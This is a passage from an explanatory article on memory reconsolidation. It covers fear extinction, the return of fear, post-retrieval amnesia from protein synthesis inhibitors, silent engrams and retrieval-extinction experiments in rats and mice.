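# Memory reconsolidation and the erasure of learned associations

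## Why extinguished fear returns, and how erasure is tested

Memory reconsolidation is a proposed process that makes a memory stable again after retrieval has made it changeable. Researchers study it mostly through learned fear, since a rat or a person can acquire a fear in minutes and keep it for years. An animal that fears a tone will stop reacting once it learns that the tone is now harmless. Yet the old fear usually survives and may return days or weeks later, much as a phobia can return after successful therapy. Researchers want to know whether retrieving the memory first lets the new learning change the stored association itself. The alternative is gating, in which the association stays in place and something else blocks its effect in some circumstances. The same question arises for artificial neural networks, where further training might remove a learned computation or only block its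 output.

### Teaching a fear and measuring it

*Fear Extinction in Rodents* (Chang, Knapska and colleagues, 2009) describes a typical three-day procedure. On the first day, a rat is placed in a small chamber with a floor of steel rods. After three minutes, a loudspeaker plays a ten-second tone, and during the tone's last second the floor delivers a one-milliampere shock. The rat gets five such pairings, a little over a minute apart. The tone is the conditioned stimulus (CS), a neutral cue that the rat learns to fear only because the shock follows it. The shock is the unconditioned stimulus (US), which is unpleasant without any training.

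Rats show fear by freezing, which means they stop all movement except breathing. A sensor under the chamber reads the rat's movement five times a second. The software scores freezing only when at least five readings in a row fall below a threshold, so a brief pause does not count. The usual measure is the percentage of time the rat spends frozen.

The second day is for extinction, which means presenting the CS repeatedly without the US until the response declines. The rat hears 30 tones and gets no shocks, in a chamber with different lighting and a different smell. On the third day it hears the tones again. Control rats spend the second day in the same chamber without hearing any tones, and at test they still freeze. Simple forgetting does not explain the difference. Barad (2006) points out in *Is extinction of fear erasure or inhibition?* that conditioned fear that is left alone lasts a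 rat's lifetime more or less unchanged.

In human studies, the CS might be a coloured square and the US a mild shock to the wrist. Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 242 such studies in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*. Experimenters usually add a second cue, the CS−, which is never paired with the shock, and measure learning as the difference between the responses to the shocked cue, the CS+, and to the CS−. The response may be skin conductance, which rises as the sweat glands become active, or fear-potentiated startle, in which fear strengthens a reflex such as the blink to a sudden noise. Participants may also rate their fear or how strongly they expect the shock. These measures need not agree, and researchers can combine them in many ways. Anderson and colleagues warn that even the common index of how well extinction lasts has several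 formulas, which lets researchers choose among them and makes results harder to replicate.

### A rule on which extinction is unlearning

The best-known mathematical account of conditioning is the rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. In its simplest form, one number *w* stands for the strength of the association between CS and US, and each trial changes it by

change in *w* = η(*r* − *w*)

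Here *r* is the outcome, 1 for a shock and 0 for none, and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the observed and expected outcomes.

If η = 0.3, the first pairing raises *w* from 0 to 0.30, the second raises it to 0.51, and the fifth brings it to 0.83. When the shocks stop, *r* is 0 and each tone removes 30% of the remaining *w*, which falls to 0.58, 0.41, 0.29, and, after 30 tones, about 0.00002. The rule stores only *w*, so this rat should now behave like one that has never heard the tone. Waiting a month should change nothing, and a new pairing should raise *w* to 0.30, as the first one did. The rule therefore predicts that extinction is unlearning, and Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017), in *The computational nature of memory modification*, call that prediction the rule's main weakness.

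### Four ways the fear comes back

Ivan Pavlov found in his dogs that an extinguished response returns by itself if time passes, an effect he named spontaneous recovery. Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, reports that in his laboratory responding on the first test trial can match the level at the end of conditioning, though responding on the second usually does not. *Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction* reports that standard extinction in rats appeared successful one day later, but the fear was back at 21 days.

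Extinguished fear also returns when the animal meets the CS outside the place where extinction happened, an effect called renewal. In *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*, Charles, Moriarty and colleagues conditioned rats in one chamber, extinguished the fear over four sessions in a second, and then played the tone in both. On the first test tone, all 16 rats that had begun extinction a day after conditioning froze more in the original chamber, as did 14 of the 16 that had waited 27 days. In a second experiment, the rats were tested in the extinction chamber and in a third chamber that was familiar but had never been paired with shock. Of the 32 rats, 29 froze more in the third chamber.

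Renewal can occur even when extinction training continues long after the animals stop showing fear. Bouton describes an experiment in which rats received eight conditioning trials and then 84 extinction trials. The rats stopped showing fear after about 20 extinction trials, but the other 60 or so did not prevent renewal. Other laboratories have found renewal after more than 160 extinction trials.

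Reinstatement is the return of the extinguished response after the US has occurred alone. The experimenter gives a few shocks without any tone, and the next day the tone frightens the rat again. In Bouton's experiments, the fear returned only if the shocks came in the chamber where he later tested the tone, and fear of the chamber had much less effect on a tone that had never been extinguished. These results suggest that reinstatement is more than a general jumpiness caused by shock. In their protocol, Chang and colleagues test for this by shocking some rats in the test chamber, some elsewhere and some not at all.

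The fourth kind of evidence, fast relearning, is less consistent. Rabbits that have learned and then lost a conditioned eye-blink relearn it faster than rabbits new to the cue learn it, suggesting that part of the association survived. *Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear* (Williams, Kim and Lattal, 2019) examines rapid relearning of fear of a place. But slow relearning is poor evidence of erasure, because in some fear experiments that Bouton lists, relearning after many extinction trials was slower than the original learning even though other evidence showed that the first association had survived.

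### A second memory

The Rescorla–Wagner rule can explain renewal if the chamber is treated as a cue, because the full rule predicts shock from the summed weights of all the cues present. If the tone enters extinction with a weight of 0.83, the chamber starts at 0, and the two learn at the same rate, each unshocked tone lowers both weights equally. The rat stops freezing when the tone's weight reaches about 0.42 and the chamber's about −0.42, because the sum is then zero. When the rat is moved elsewhere, the tone's remaining 0.42 produces fear again. On this account, the extinction chamber has become a general safety signal, which kept the tone from losing all of its weight.

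To test this, Charles and colleagues taught their rats to fear a click in a third chamber, then played it in the other two. If the extinction chamber reduced fear in general, the rats should have frozen less to the click there. They froze about equally in both chambers, so the extinction chamber's effect was specific to the tone.

Bouton has argued since the 1980s that extinction is new learning, which the animal stores alongside the old. The tone now has two meanings, "shock follows" and "no shock follows", and context determines which one the animal retrieves, just as "Fire!" means one thing in a cinema and another at a shooting range. The second meaning learned depends on context much more than the first. On this account, fear returns even in a third chamber, where nothing bad has happened, because the rat has left the place where it retrieves the extinction memory but can still retrieve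 the fear memory. Bouton also counts time as a context, so he treats spontaneous recovery as renewal caused by a change in time rather than place.

Independent evidence supports treating the passage of time as a change of context. Cody Brooks, working partly with Bouton, presented a brief extra cue at various points during extinction and again just before the test. The cue reduced spontaneous recovery and, in other experiments, renewal. A reminder of extinction would be expected to reduce both if they happen because the animal fails to retrieve the extinction memory.

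The harder objection is that the account defines "context" loosely. Theorists have used the word to mean the conditioning box, the recent history of events, and a random drift of background elements. Gershman and colleagues regard this as the main gap in such theories and try to fill it with latent causes, which are hidden states of the world that a learner infers to explain a group of similar experiences.

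### Does extinction also weaken the original?

In *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating*, Bellfy and Kwapis (2020) think extinction probably both forms a second memory and damages the first. They note that responding often recovers only in part. They also point to synaptic changes that resemble depotentiation, a reversal of the strengthening that learning produced at the connections between neurons.

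Partial recovery of fear after extinction is weak evidence that part of the original association was erased. Suppose that the fear an animal shows equals the strength of the original association minus whatever part of the extinction memory the situation retrieves, and that both memories have a strength of 0.8. In the extinction chamber, the rat retrieves all of the extinction memory and shows no fear. In another chamber, it retrieves half and shows fear of 0.4, although the original association is intact. The rat would show the same fear if extinction had weakened the original association to 0.4 and the new chamber retrieved none of the extinction memory.

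The synaptic evidence is also limited because, as Barad notes, experimenters can produce depotentiation only within minutes to an hour of the original strengthening, whereas extinction works days later. He thought this suggested that timing might matter, and experiments by Karyn Myers and colleagues in 2006 seemed to support him. Their rats showed spontaneous recovery, renewal and reinstatement when extinction began 72 hours after conditioning, but none of these when it began 10 minutes after. Barad concluded that early extinction erases the learned fear, while late extinction inhibits it.

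The idea that early extinction erases fear has not held up well. *Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction* reports no spontaneous recovery after early extinction, but lists four studies with the opposite result. According to Charles and colleagues, researchers now generally accept that extinction within minutes of conditioning lasts less well than extinction a day later. The review *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning* (2021) concludes that extinction does not depend "substantially on erasure". It is probably right to leave room, as that wording does, for a small contribution from erasure.

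### What a recovery test can prove

If fear returns with no new pairing of tone and shock, and the experimenter has ruled out general jumpiness, then at least part of the original association must have survived. Recovery tests are important because they allow this inference. *Interference Conditions of the Reconsolidation Process in Humans* uses renewal to tell a damaged memory from an extinguished one, since only the extinguished memory should return.

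Inferring erasure from the absence of fear is much less safe. With the same numbers, suppose a rat shows no fear in the second chamber after a new treatment. The original association may have dropped from 0.8 to zero. The treatment might instead have made the extinction memory easier to retrieve, so that all 0.8 of it carries over to the second chamber. Or it might have doubled the extinction memory to 1.6, so that the half that carries over is enough to cancel the original association. All three cases look identical because a rat cannot freeze for less than 0% of the time.

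Other explanations for absent recovery are plausible. Brooks's cue reduced recovery by reminding animals of extinction, and nothing suggested that it changed the original memory. *Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction* compared three modified extinction procedures and found no recovery at 21 days after any of them, so absent recovery is hard to attribute to a single mechanism. *Behavioral and neural bases of extinction learning in Hermissenda*, a study of a sea slug, is appropriately cautious in saying that if a sensitive test finds no recovery, the memory is absent "or is at least undetectable".

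Recovery tests can fail to detect a return of fear. In the second experiment by Charles and colleagues, 29 of 32 rats showed renewal on the first test tone, but only 21 of 32 did when the experimenters averaged over five tones, because each unshocked tone is itself another extinction trial. Groups are also often small (Chang and colleagues suggest 8 to 16 animals), so an experiment may find no significant return of fear only because it had too few animals. A convincing case for erasure would need several different recovery tests, at long delays, to show no return of fear in groups large enough to reveal a modest effect. It would also need other evidence that the fear was not just strongly inhibited.

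### The reconsolidation hypothesis

A new memory becomes stable over the hours after learning, through a process called consolidation. During those hours, drugs that stop cells from making new proteins can disrupt consolidation. The same drugs have little effect if given later, and for most of the twentieth century researchers thought a consolidated memory was fixed.

According to the reconsolidation hypothesis, retrieving a stored memory can return it from a stable state to a modifiable one, a change known as destabilisation. The memory then has to become stable again, and until it does, a drug or new learning can alter the original memory. This period is called the reconsolidation window. Gershman and colleagues prefer to call the experimental findings "post-retrieval memory modification", because the term "reconsolidation" presupposes one explanation of them.

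Some researchers have tried to use the reconsolidation window by starting ordinary extinction shortly after a single reminder, a procedure called retrieval-extinction. Critics can argue that this merely improves extinction rather than erases the memory. The effect of a drug given after a brief reminder is harder to explain that way, because one or two tones without a shock teach the animal very little about safety. Modern work on reconsolidation began with a drug given this way.

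## Blocking protein synthesis after retrieval: lost memory or lost access?

The idea behind the drug experiments dates from 1968, when James Misanin, Ralph Miller and Donald Lewis taught rats to fear a cue and, a day later, gave them an electroconvulsive shock, a current through the brain that causes a seizure. Researchers knew that a seizure right after learning causes amnesia, which they attributed to failed consolidation. A day-old memory should already have been consolidated, and it did survive when the seizure came without the cue. But when the experimenters presented the cue just before the seizure, the rats later behaved as if they had forgotten their fear. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How Fear Memory is Updated*, trace the concept of reconsolidation to this result.

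A seizure disturbs the whole brain, so the experiment could not show which process the rats needed to keep their memory. Three decades later, another group tried a more selective treatment.

### An injection after a single tone

In *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*, Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000) infused anisomycin, an antibiotic that stops cells from making proteins, into the lateral and basal nuclei of the amygdala. Many researchers think rats store the association between tone and shock in this region deep in the brain. Earlier work had found that the same infusion shortly after training prevents the fear from consolidating.

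The rats first learned that a tone predicted a shock. The next day they heard the tone without a shock as a reminder, and shortly afterwards the experimenters infused either anisomycin or a drug-free solution. On later tests, the rats given anisomycin froze less to the tone than those given the drug-free solution. The result was the same when the reminder came 14 days after conditioning.

Other rats received anisomycin without first hearing the tone, and they kept their fear. The drug therefore had not simply damaged the amygdala or left the rats unable to freeze. Rats that heard the tone but received the drug six hours later also kept their fear, so the memory was vulnerable only for a limited time.

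The drug's effect is hard to explain as a failure to store something the rats learned during the reminder. The tone came without a shock, so they would probably have learned that it was now safe, and blocking that lesson should have left them more afraid. They might also have learned to fear the chamber where they heard the reminder, but rats that failed to store that new fear should still have remembered the old one. Nader and his co-authors concluded that the original association had become unstable and needed new protein to last.

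They also suggested how this might work. Learning strengthens synapses, the connections between neurons, and retrieval might add a chemical tag that makes the strengthened synapses unstable again. A tagged synapse would keep working for a few hours but would need new protein to stay strong after that.

If retrieval destabilises a memory, a second drug that prevents destabilisation should protect the memory from anisomycin. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe experiments of this kind in *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms*. Blocking either a type of calcium channel or a cannabinoid receptor prevented the amnesia that a protein synthesis inhibitor otherwise causes after retrieval. In another brain region, the nucleus accumbens, a drug that stops cells from breaking down proteins also protected memory from anisomycin. These results are some of the best evidence that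 destabilisation is a separate step, because the animals received the amnesia-causing drug and still remembered.

### When a reminder leaves the memory intact

A memory that became fragile every time it was retrieved would be a disadvantage, and researchers soon found circumstances, which they call boundary conditions, in which the drugs had no effect.

Milekic and Alberini (2002), in *Temporally Graded Requirement for Protein Synthesis following Memory Reactivation*, tested whether the effect of blocking protein synthesis depends on the age of the memory. They put each rat in the lit half of a box and gave it a two-second foot shock when it stepped into the dark half, which rats prefer. A rat that remembers the shock waits before stepping through again. After 2, 7, 14 or 28 days, they measured this delay, up to 540 seconds. The test also served as the reminder, and immediately afterwards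 they injected each rat under the skin with anisomycin or salt water. They tested all the rats again two days later.

| Age of memory at the reminder | Delay before and after anisomycin | Delay before and after salt water |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 485 s, then 72 s | 398 s, then 420 s |
| 7 days | 445 s, then 218 s | 402 s, then 443 s |
| 14 days | 379 s, then 352 s | 458 s, then 461 s |
| 28 days | 421 s, then 368 s | 409 s, then 479 s |

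Anisomycin cut the delay by 85% when the memory was two days old and by 51% when it was seven days old. The changes for older memories were not statistically significant. Milekic and Alberini concluded that an old, fully consolidated memory does not become fragile when an animal recalls it.

Their groups had only 8 to 15 rats, so the non-significant results are weak evidence of no effect. At 28 days, the delay fell by 53 seconds after anisomycin and rose by 70 seconds after salt water, so a smaller effect may have escaped detection. The control without a reminder may also have missed an effect. Rats in that control that received anisomycin at two days later waited 287 seconds, compared with 420 seconds for the salt-water rats, but the difference was not statistically significant.

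The age limit also conflicts with the amygdala experiment, in which a 14-day-old fear memory was still vulnerable. Milekic and Alberini point out that they used a different task and that their drug reached the whole brain. Carneiro, Amorim and Amaral (2023) pooled the published experiments in *A meta-analysis of the effect of protein synthesis inhibitors on rodent fear conditioning* and found that these drugs had a robust effect on reconsolidation. The size of the effect varied with the timing of the drug and the length of the re-exposure, but was not associated with the age of the memory or the strength of the training.

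Age and strength may still matter. Akinobu Suzuki and colleagues reported in 2004 that older and stronger fear memories in mice were harder to disrupt, but that a longer re-exposure could make them vulnerable. If experimenters tend to give old or strong memories longer reminders, a comparison across studies could miss the effect of age and strength. This evidence makes a strict age limit hard to defend. It fits better with the view that the older or stronger a memory is, the longer the reminder it needs.

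Longer re-exposure is not always better, though, because a long one becomes extinction training. On the trace dominance view, the drug disrupts whichever process is dominant when it is given. The same injection therefore impairs the old fear after a brief reminder, but after many cues without shock it impairs the new extinction memory, and the animal stays afraid.

Tone fear in the amygdala does not seem to follow this rule. LeDoux, Duvarci and Nader, in *Intra-Amygdala Anisomycin Blocks the Reconsolidation of Briefly Reactivated or Extinguished Auditory Fear Memories*, compared 30 seconds of tone with 600 seconds. Anisomycin disrupted the fear memory after both, even though the longer exposure was enough for extinction. They contrast this with taste aversion experiments, in which giving the drug after retrieval blocked extinction and so kept the aversion strong. Chen and colleagues list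 several competing accounts of how reconsolidation and extinction are related, including one in which a stable period separates them, and conclude that the balance between them is unpredictable.

The place and time of the injection matter too. In *Inhibition of prefrontal protein synthesis following recall does not disrupt memory*, Blum, Runyan and Dash (2006) infused anisomycin into the prefrontal cortex after a reminder, at a dose known to impair consolidation there, and the rats kept their fear. In earlier work, the same dose had disrupted reconsolidation of this kind of fear when infused into the hippocampus, a region important for remembering places and events.

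Chen and colleagues put the window for disrupting a memory at roughly half an hour to six hours after retrieval, but the studies in their table disagree about when it closes. A drug that blocks stress-hormone receptors in the amygdala had no effect at six hours. Phalloidin, which locks the protein filaments that give synapses their shape, disrupted the reconsolidation of tone fear even at six hours, but that of place fear only at half an hour.

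### Failures to find the effect

Some laboratories have followed the standard procedure and found no amnesia. In *Lack of drug-induced post-retrieval amnesia for auditory fear memories in rats*, Luyten, Schnell and colleagues (2021) reported seven experiments on tone fear, several of them replications of published work. They tested anisomycin, cycloheximide, rapamycin and propranolol, a beta-blocker also tried in people. None of the drugs reduced freezing on a later drug-free test. The researchers describe their experiments as well powered, though most groups had eight rats and the smallest had five. They injected the drugs into the body, so their results count more directly against other experiments that did the same than against those that infused drugs into the amygdala.

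*Interfering With Contextual Fear Memories by Post-reactivation Administration of Propranolol in Mice* reports a similar series of failures with fear of a place. After several attempts with propranolol, the experimenters suspected that the reminder was the problem. They added a group that received anisomycin to check whether the reminder was destabilising the memory at all. Neither drug reduced fear.

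Their suspicion is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test. If a drug causes amnesia, researchers infer that the reminder destabilised the memory, and if it does not, they can infer that the reminder failed to do so, so either result fits the hypothesis. To test it properly, they would need a sign of destabilisation that they could measure before the memory test, such as the breakdown of proteins at synapses that Guo and colleagues describe. The pooled result of Carneiro and colleagues makes it unlikely that the effect is a fluke of one laboratory, but a meta-analysis can only include experiments that researchers chose to report. Carneiro and colleagues call for rigorous confirmatory experiments with larger groups.

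### The case for lost access

Even where the amnesia is real, an animal that does not freeze may still have the memory but be unable to retrieve it. Ralph Miller, who took part in the 1968 experiment, later became a leading critic of the usual interpretation that the memory is lost. He and Louis Matzel compared that interpretation to unplugging a computer's monitor and concluding from the dark screen that the cable stored the data.

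Such doubts date back to the first reconsolidation experiments. The three researchers who ran the 1968 study published *Recovery of Memory following Amnesia* in the same year. Many studies in the 1970s found that memories lost to amnesic treatments could return after a reminder, such as a weak form of the original shock or time in the training chamber. Memories can also recover with time alone. Matthew Lattal and Ted Abel reported in 2004 that anisomycin given after retrieval of a place fear caused only a temporary impairment.

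Pascale Gisquet-Verrier and David Riccio offer the most developed version of this view. It rests on state-dependent learning, in which an animal recalls something best when its bodily state matches the one it learned in. Gisquet-Verrier (2022), in *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?*, argues that the brain still stores a memory after an amnesic drug is given, but the drug changes the animal's internal state, and that state becomes one of the cues for retrieval. By the time of the test, the drug has worn off, so that cue is missing.

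This account can explain the controls in the amygdala experiment if a drug state attaches only to a memory that is active at the time. The reminder activates the fear memory, so a rat that receives anisomycin immediately afterwards stores the drug state with it. Without a reminder, or six hours after one, the memory is inactive and the drug state does not attach to it. The account therefore predicts amnesia in the same groups as the reconsolidation hypothesis does.

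The two accounts predict different results if the rat receives the drug a second time, shortly before the test. If the memory is gone, another dose of a drug that blocks protein synthesis should not bring it back, but if the drug state is a missing cue, the second dose should restore the memory. Gisquet-Verrier reports that memory does return under these conditions, and that experimenters have found this repeatedly with different amnesic treatments.

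Those who believe the memory is lost have a good explanation for recovery after ordinary reminders. Amnesic treatments rarely remove all of a memory, and a reminder might teach the animal enough to rebuild it from what is left. Schneider, Tyler and Jinich (1974), in *Recovery From Retrograde Amnesia*, tested this in rats made amnesic with electroconvulsive shock. Memory recovered over repeated test trials. At least some of this recovery was new learning, because it did not occur when the experimenters removed the opportunity for conditioning during those trials, for example by changing the cues in the apparatus.

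That reply does not apply to a second dose of the drug, because anisomycin gives the rat no information about tones and shocks and should hinder new learning. If the drug made rats ill, they might move less and appear to freeze, but experimenters can check for that by giving it to untrained rats.

State dependency is a less natural explanation for the experiments in which a second drug protected the memory. Those animals also had a protein synthesis inhibitor in the brain after retrieval but not at the test, so they should have been missing the same cue. A supporter of state dependency would have to argue that the calcium-channel or cannabinoid drug changed the internal state, or stopped that state from becoming part of the memory. That is possible, but the destabilisation account had already predicted the result.

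Nader and Hardt (2009), in *A single standard for memory*, defend reconsolidation by arguing that it is supported by the same definitions and kinds of evidence as consolidation, so a critic cannot accept one and dismiss the other on those grounds. Gisquet-Verrier accepts the parallel but rejects both consolidation and reconsolidation. The dispute is therefore about whether drugs that block protein synthesis ever remove a stored memory, not only when they are given after retrieval.

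### Tagging the cells that hold a memory

In 2000, Nader and his co-authors had suggested a way to settle the question, which was to find a physical marker of a memory in the brain and look for it after the amnesic treatment. The marker would be gone if the memory had been lost, but still present if only retrieval had failed. In 2015, Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues ran something close to this test in mice and got a result that neither side had quite expected.

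They worked with engram cells, which are neurons that are active during learning and bring the memory back when reactivated. *United states of amnesia* (Ortega-de San Luis and Ryan, 2018) describes how these cells are tagged. Active neurons switch on a gene called *c-fos*. The experimenters used genetically altered mice and an injected virus to make neurons that switched on *c-fos* also produce channelrhodopsin, a protein that lets blue light activate them. Doxycycline, an antibiotic in the food, kept this system off. The experimenters removed it about a day before training, so only cells active while the drug was absent made the protein.

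The mice received shocks in one chamber and, immediately afterwards, an injection of anisomycin or salt water. The next day, those that had received anisomycin froze much less in that chamber. A day later, the experimenters put all the mice in a different chamber, where they had no reason to be afraid, and shone blue light through a fibre onto the tagged cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Both groups froze only when the light was on, and they froze equally. The following day, the anisomycin group was still amnesic in the original chamber.

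Light did not cause freezing in mice whose cells had been tagged in a chamber without shocks, so activating a random group of neurons was not enough. It also did not cause freezing when the experimenters had disrupted learning itself by silencing CA1, a later stage of the hippocampus, during training. Amnesic mice also avoided the part of a box where the light came on. The result also held for fear of a tone, with tagged cells in the lateral amygdala. This matters because Nader's group had suggested that the distinction between storage and retrieval might not apply to simple tone fear, where the tone activates the memory automatically.

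Ryan and colleagues then found that, in normal mice, tagged cells responded more strongly than their untagged neighbours to input from the entorhinal cortex, which feeds information into the hippocampus. The tagged cells also had more dendritic spines, the small bumps on a neuron that receive most of its excitatory connections. Anisomycin removed both differences. By the standard proposed in 2000, the loss of these markers should have meant the memory was gone, but light could still bring back the fear.

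One difference between tagged and untagged cells survived anisomycin. Tagged cells in the dentate gyrus were still more likely to connect with tagged cells in CA3, the next region along, than with untagged ones. The team proposed that the brain stores a memory in the pattern of connections between engram cells, and that the strengthened synapses serve mainly to let ordinary cues reach those cells.

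In most of this work, the team gave mice anisomycin after learning, which is relevant to consolidation. They also tested amnesia after retrieval, using 11 mice in each group. A day after training, light made the mice freeze. The next day, the team returned them to the shock chamber as a reminder and injected them with anisomycin or salt water. The day after that, the anisomycin group froze less in the chamber, as the reconsolidation hypothesis predicts. But a day later, light made both groups freeze, so the fear had survived a treatment that many researchers would have described as blocking its reconsolidation.

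That result comes from a single experiment on fear of a place, in which the team shone light on the hippocampus. When the team tested tone fear in the amygdala, and when it measured spines and synaptic strength, it had given the drug after learning rather than after retrieval. A more direct test would repeat the 2000 experiment, with a tone as the reminder and anisomycin in the amygdala, and then shine light on tagged amygdala cells.

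### Silent engrams

Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues, from the same laboratory, followed up the finding in *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia* (2017). They call an engram silent if light can activate it to produce recall but natural cues cannot. Light still brought back the fear eight days after learning, the longest delay they tested, although the tagged cells had too few spines throughout.

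At a quarter of the laser's power, the light made normal mice freeze but not amnesic mice. It activated the tagged cells of the dentate gyrus similarly in both groups, but in the amnesic mice it reactivated fewer tagged cells downstream, in CA3 and the amygdala. At half power, the difference between the groups disappeared. Anisomycin had therefore weakened the memory's connections beyond the dentate gyrus, and stronger light compensated for the loss.

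Roy and colleagues then used a piece of the tetanus toxin to silence particular connections. Light still produced recall when they silenced the input to the dentate gyrus, but not when they silenced the output from its tagged cells to CA3. Light-driven recall thus depends on the connections downstream of the stimulated cells. However, normal mice with the same output silenced still showed fear of the original chamber, probably because natural recall can use the entorhinal cortex's direct connection to CA3 instead.

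In a last experiment, the team made engram cells in amnesic mice produce extra PAK1, an enzyme that promotes spine growth. This restored the missing spines, and the mice again froze in the chamber where they had received the shocks.

### What light-driven recall can prove

Light may bypass whatever the drug destroyed. Suppose the chamber activates the tagged cells with strength *a*, those cells drive fear with strength *b*, and the fear an animal shows is *a* × *b*. In a normal mouse, both are 1. If anisomycin reduces *a* to zero, the mouse shows no fear in the chamber. But light activates the cells directly, so the mouse freezes with strength *b*, which is still 1. The freezing proves that the connection from the cells to fear has survived, but not that the animal still has any information linking that fear to the chamber.

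The weak-light result is a complication because *b* had also fallen. A strong enough light can hide partial damage, so equal freezing under strong light is poor evidence that the memory is undamaged.

Two findings suggest that the link from the chamber had survived as well. First, Ryan and colleagues tagged the cells active in a harmless chamber and then gave anisomycin. Later, in another chamber, they activated those cells with light while shocking the mice. The mice then feared the harmless chamber, where they had never been shocked, and those given anisomycin feared it as much as the others. No light was on during this test, so the sight and smell of the chamber must have reached the tagged cells. Second, the extra PAK1 made an ordinary cue effective again without any new pairing with shock, and growing more spines at random would not be expected to teach a mouse which chamber was dangerous.

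Both findings concern anisomycin given after an experience, before the memory had consolidated. For amnesia after retrieval, the only evidence that the memory survives is light-driven freezing, and the bypass objection applies fully to it. A drug given after a reminder may still remove the link from the cue and leave only the link to fear.

Changing the strength of synapses can switch a learned fear off and on. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment by Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues in which rats learned to associate a shock with light that activated auditory inputs to the amygdala. A pattern of light that weakens the synapses of these inputs abolished the fear, and a pattern that strengthens them restored it. The association may have survived the weakening, or the second pattern may have rebuilt it, since strengthening the inputs that served as the cue is much the same as teaching the association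 again.

Gisquet-Verrier draws a more radical conclusion from the tagged-cell experiments. She argues that strengthened synapses do not store the memory, because a mouse can recall a fear when researchers stimulate cells whose synapses never kept their extra strength. The stimulation would act as a reminder, reactivating part of the memory and so bringing back the rest. She compares the changes in a neuron to the growth of a muscle with exercise, since stimulating a muscle may reproduce a movement that the muscle does not store.

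The comparison explains the light-driven freezing, but it fits less well with the finding that restoring spines restored natural recall. A missing drug state also cannot explain every silent engram. Ortega-de San Luis and Ryan describe similar results in mice with a model of early Alzheimer's disease, which lost a memory without receiving any amnesic drug and recovered it under light. The state-dependency account may still be right about anisomycin. Giving amnesic mice with tagged cells a second injection before the test would help to test that account. If natural recall returned while the cells still lacked their extra spines, the loss of spines could not have caused the amnesia.

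The reviews of 2025 have not settled whether the memory is lost or only inaccessible. Chen and colleagues treat reconsolidation as an established process that updates memories, but say its neuronal mechanisms are not well understood. Guo and colleagues list protein synthesis inhibitors among the ways to erase fear, yet acknowledge that researchers still lack a plausible explanation of how erasure differs from extinction. The drug evidence does not justify their use of "erasure". A reminder followed by anisomycin can make a learned fear hard to retrieve, but in the one case where experimenters used light to test whether the fear remained, they found that it did. Using extinction training instead of the drug would at least rule out the drug state as an explanation.

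## A reminder before extinction in rats

In 2009, Marie Monfils, Joseph LeDoux and two colleagues followed the reminder with ordinary extinction instead of the drug. Their procedure, called retrieval-extinction, attracted wide interest because it needs no drug. Within a year, another group reported a version for people.

### What the gap did

In *Extinction-Reconsolidation Boundaries*, Schaeffer (2021) goes through the 2009 paper of the same name experiment by experiment. The rats first learned to fear a tone from three pairings with a shock. Every rat then heard 19 tones without shocks. One group heard all 19 in a single session. For the other four, the gap between the first tone and the remaining 18 was 10 minutes, 1 hour, 6 hours or 24 hours. The experimenters tested the rats a day later and again after a month.

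After a month, fear had returned in the rats with no gap or a gap of 6 or 24 hours, but not in those with a gap of 10 minutes or 1 hour. One would expect this pattern if the first tone opened a reconsolidation window that closed within six hours. It also matches the anisomycin experiment of 2000, in which the drug no longer worked when given six hours after the reminder.

A one-hour gap also prevented the other forms of return. Rats given this gap did not become afraid again in the chamber where they had been conditioned, and five shocks without a tone did not reinstate their fear. When the experimenters then paired the tone with a shock once more, these rats regained less fear than rats given ordinary extinction.

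In a final experiment, the rats received five new pairings. Those with the one-hour gap learned less fear than the rats without a gap, but they also learned less than rats that had never experienced the tone or the shock. Erasure alone would not explain why they learned less than new rats, because a rat whose association has dropped to zero should learn as fast as a new one. Monfils and her colleagues thought the rats had reinterpreted the tone as safe. A more ordinary explanation is that any animal learns slowly about a cue it has encountered many times without consequence. Rats that had heard 19 tones without ever being shocked would therefore be a fairer comparison than new ones. A very strong extinction memory would also produce this result.

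### Why should a gap matter?

The reminder is a tone without a shock, which makes it an extinction trial. All five groups had 19 of these trials, and only the spacing differed. The Rescorla–Wagner rule has no term for the time between trials, so it predicts the same remaining fear in every group.

The reconsolidation hypothesis does not easily explain the difference either, because the first tone of an ordinary extinction session should also open the window. Auchter, Shumake and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing the return of fear using reconsolidation updating and methylene blue*, used a similar schedule of 19 tones, about two minutes apart on average. Tones 6 to 19 in such a session come at least ten minutes after the first, so a rat in ordinary extinction hears most of its harmless tones when they are supposed to rewrite the memory of a rat given a ten-minute gap.

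The reconsolidation account holds only if the break itself has an effect. A memory may destabilise only if the reminder ends, while an unbroken run of tones may start a separate extinction memory. Gershman and colleagues offer a more developed explanation, which depends on what the animal infers about the reminder during the break.

Alternatively, the gap may make ordinary extinction work better. On this enhanced-extinction account, the old association remains, but the rat learns or retrieves the safety memory more effectively because its experiences of the harmless tone were more varied or more widely spaced. This account must explain why gaps of 10 minutes and 1 hour help but gaps of 6 and 24 hours do not. An abstract in LeDoux Lab's *2009 SfN Abstracts* (2009) even reports that fear was harder to extinguish in rats that heard a single tone 24 hours before extinction than in rats that had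 no reminder.

### Receptors at the synapse

Researchers also looked for signs of overwriting at the synapses of the lateral amygdala. When a neuron releases the transmitter glutamate, AMPA receptors on the receiving neuron open and let charged particles in, which excites the cell. A synapse with more of these receptors passes on a stronger signal. Each receptor has four subunits. *Memory, plasticity, and sleep* explains that one type of subunit, GluR2 (now also written GluA2), keeps calcium out. Receptors without GluR2 consist mainly or entirely of another subunit, GluR1, and let calcium in. The calcium sets off chemical reactions that can strengthen or weaken the synapse.

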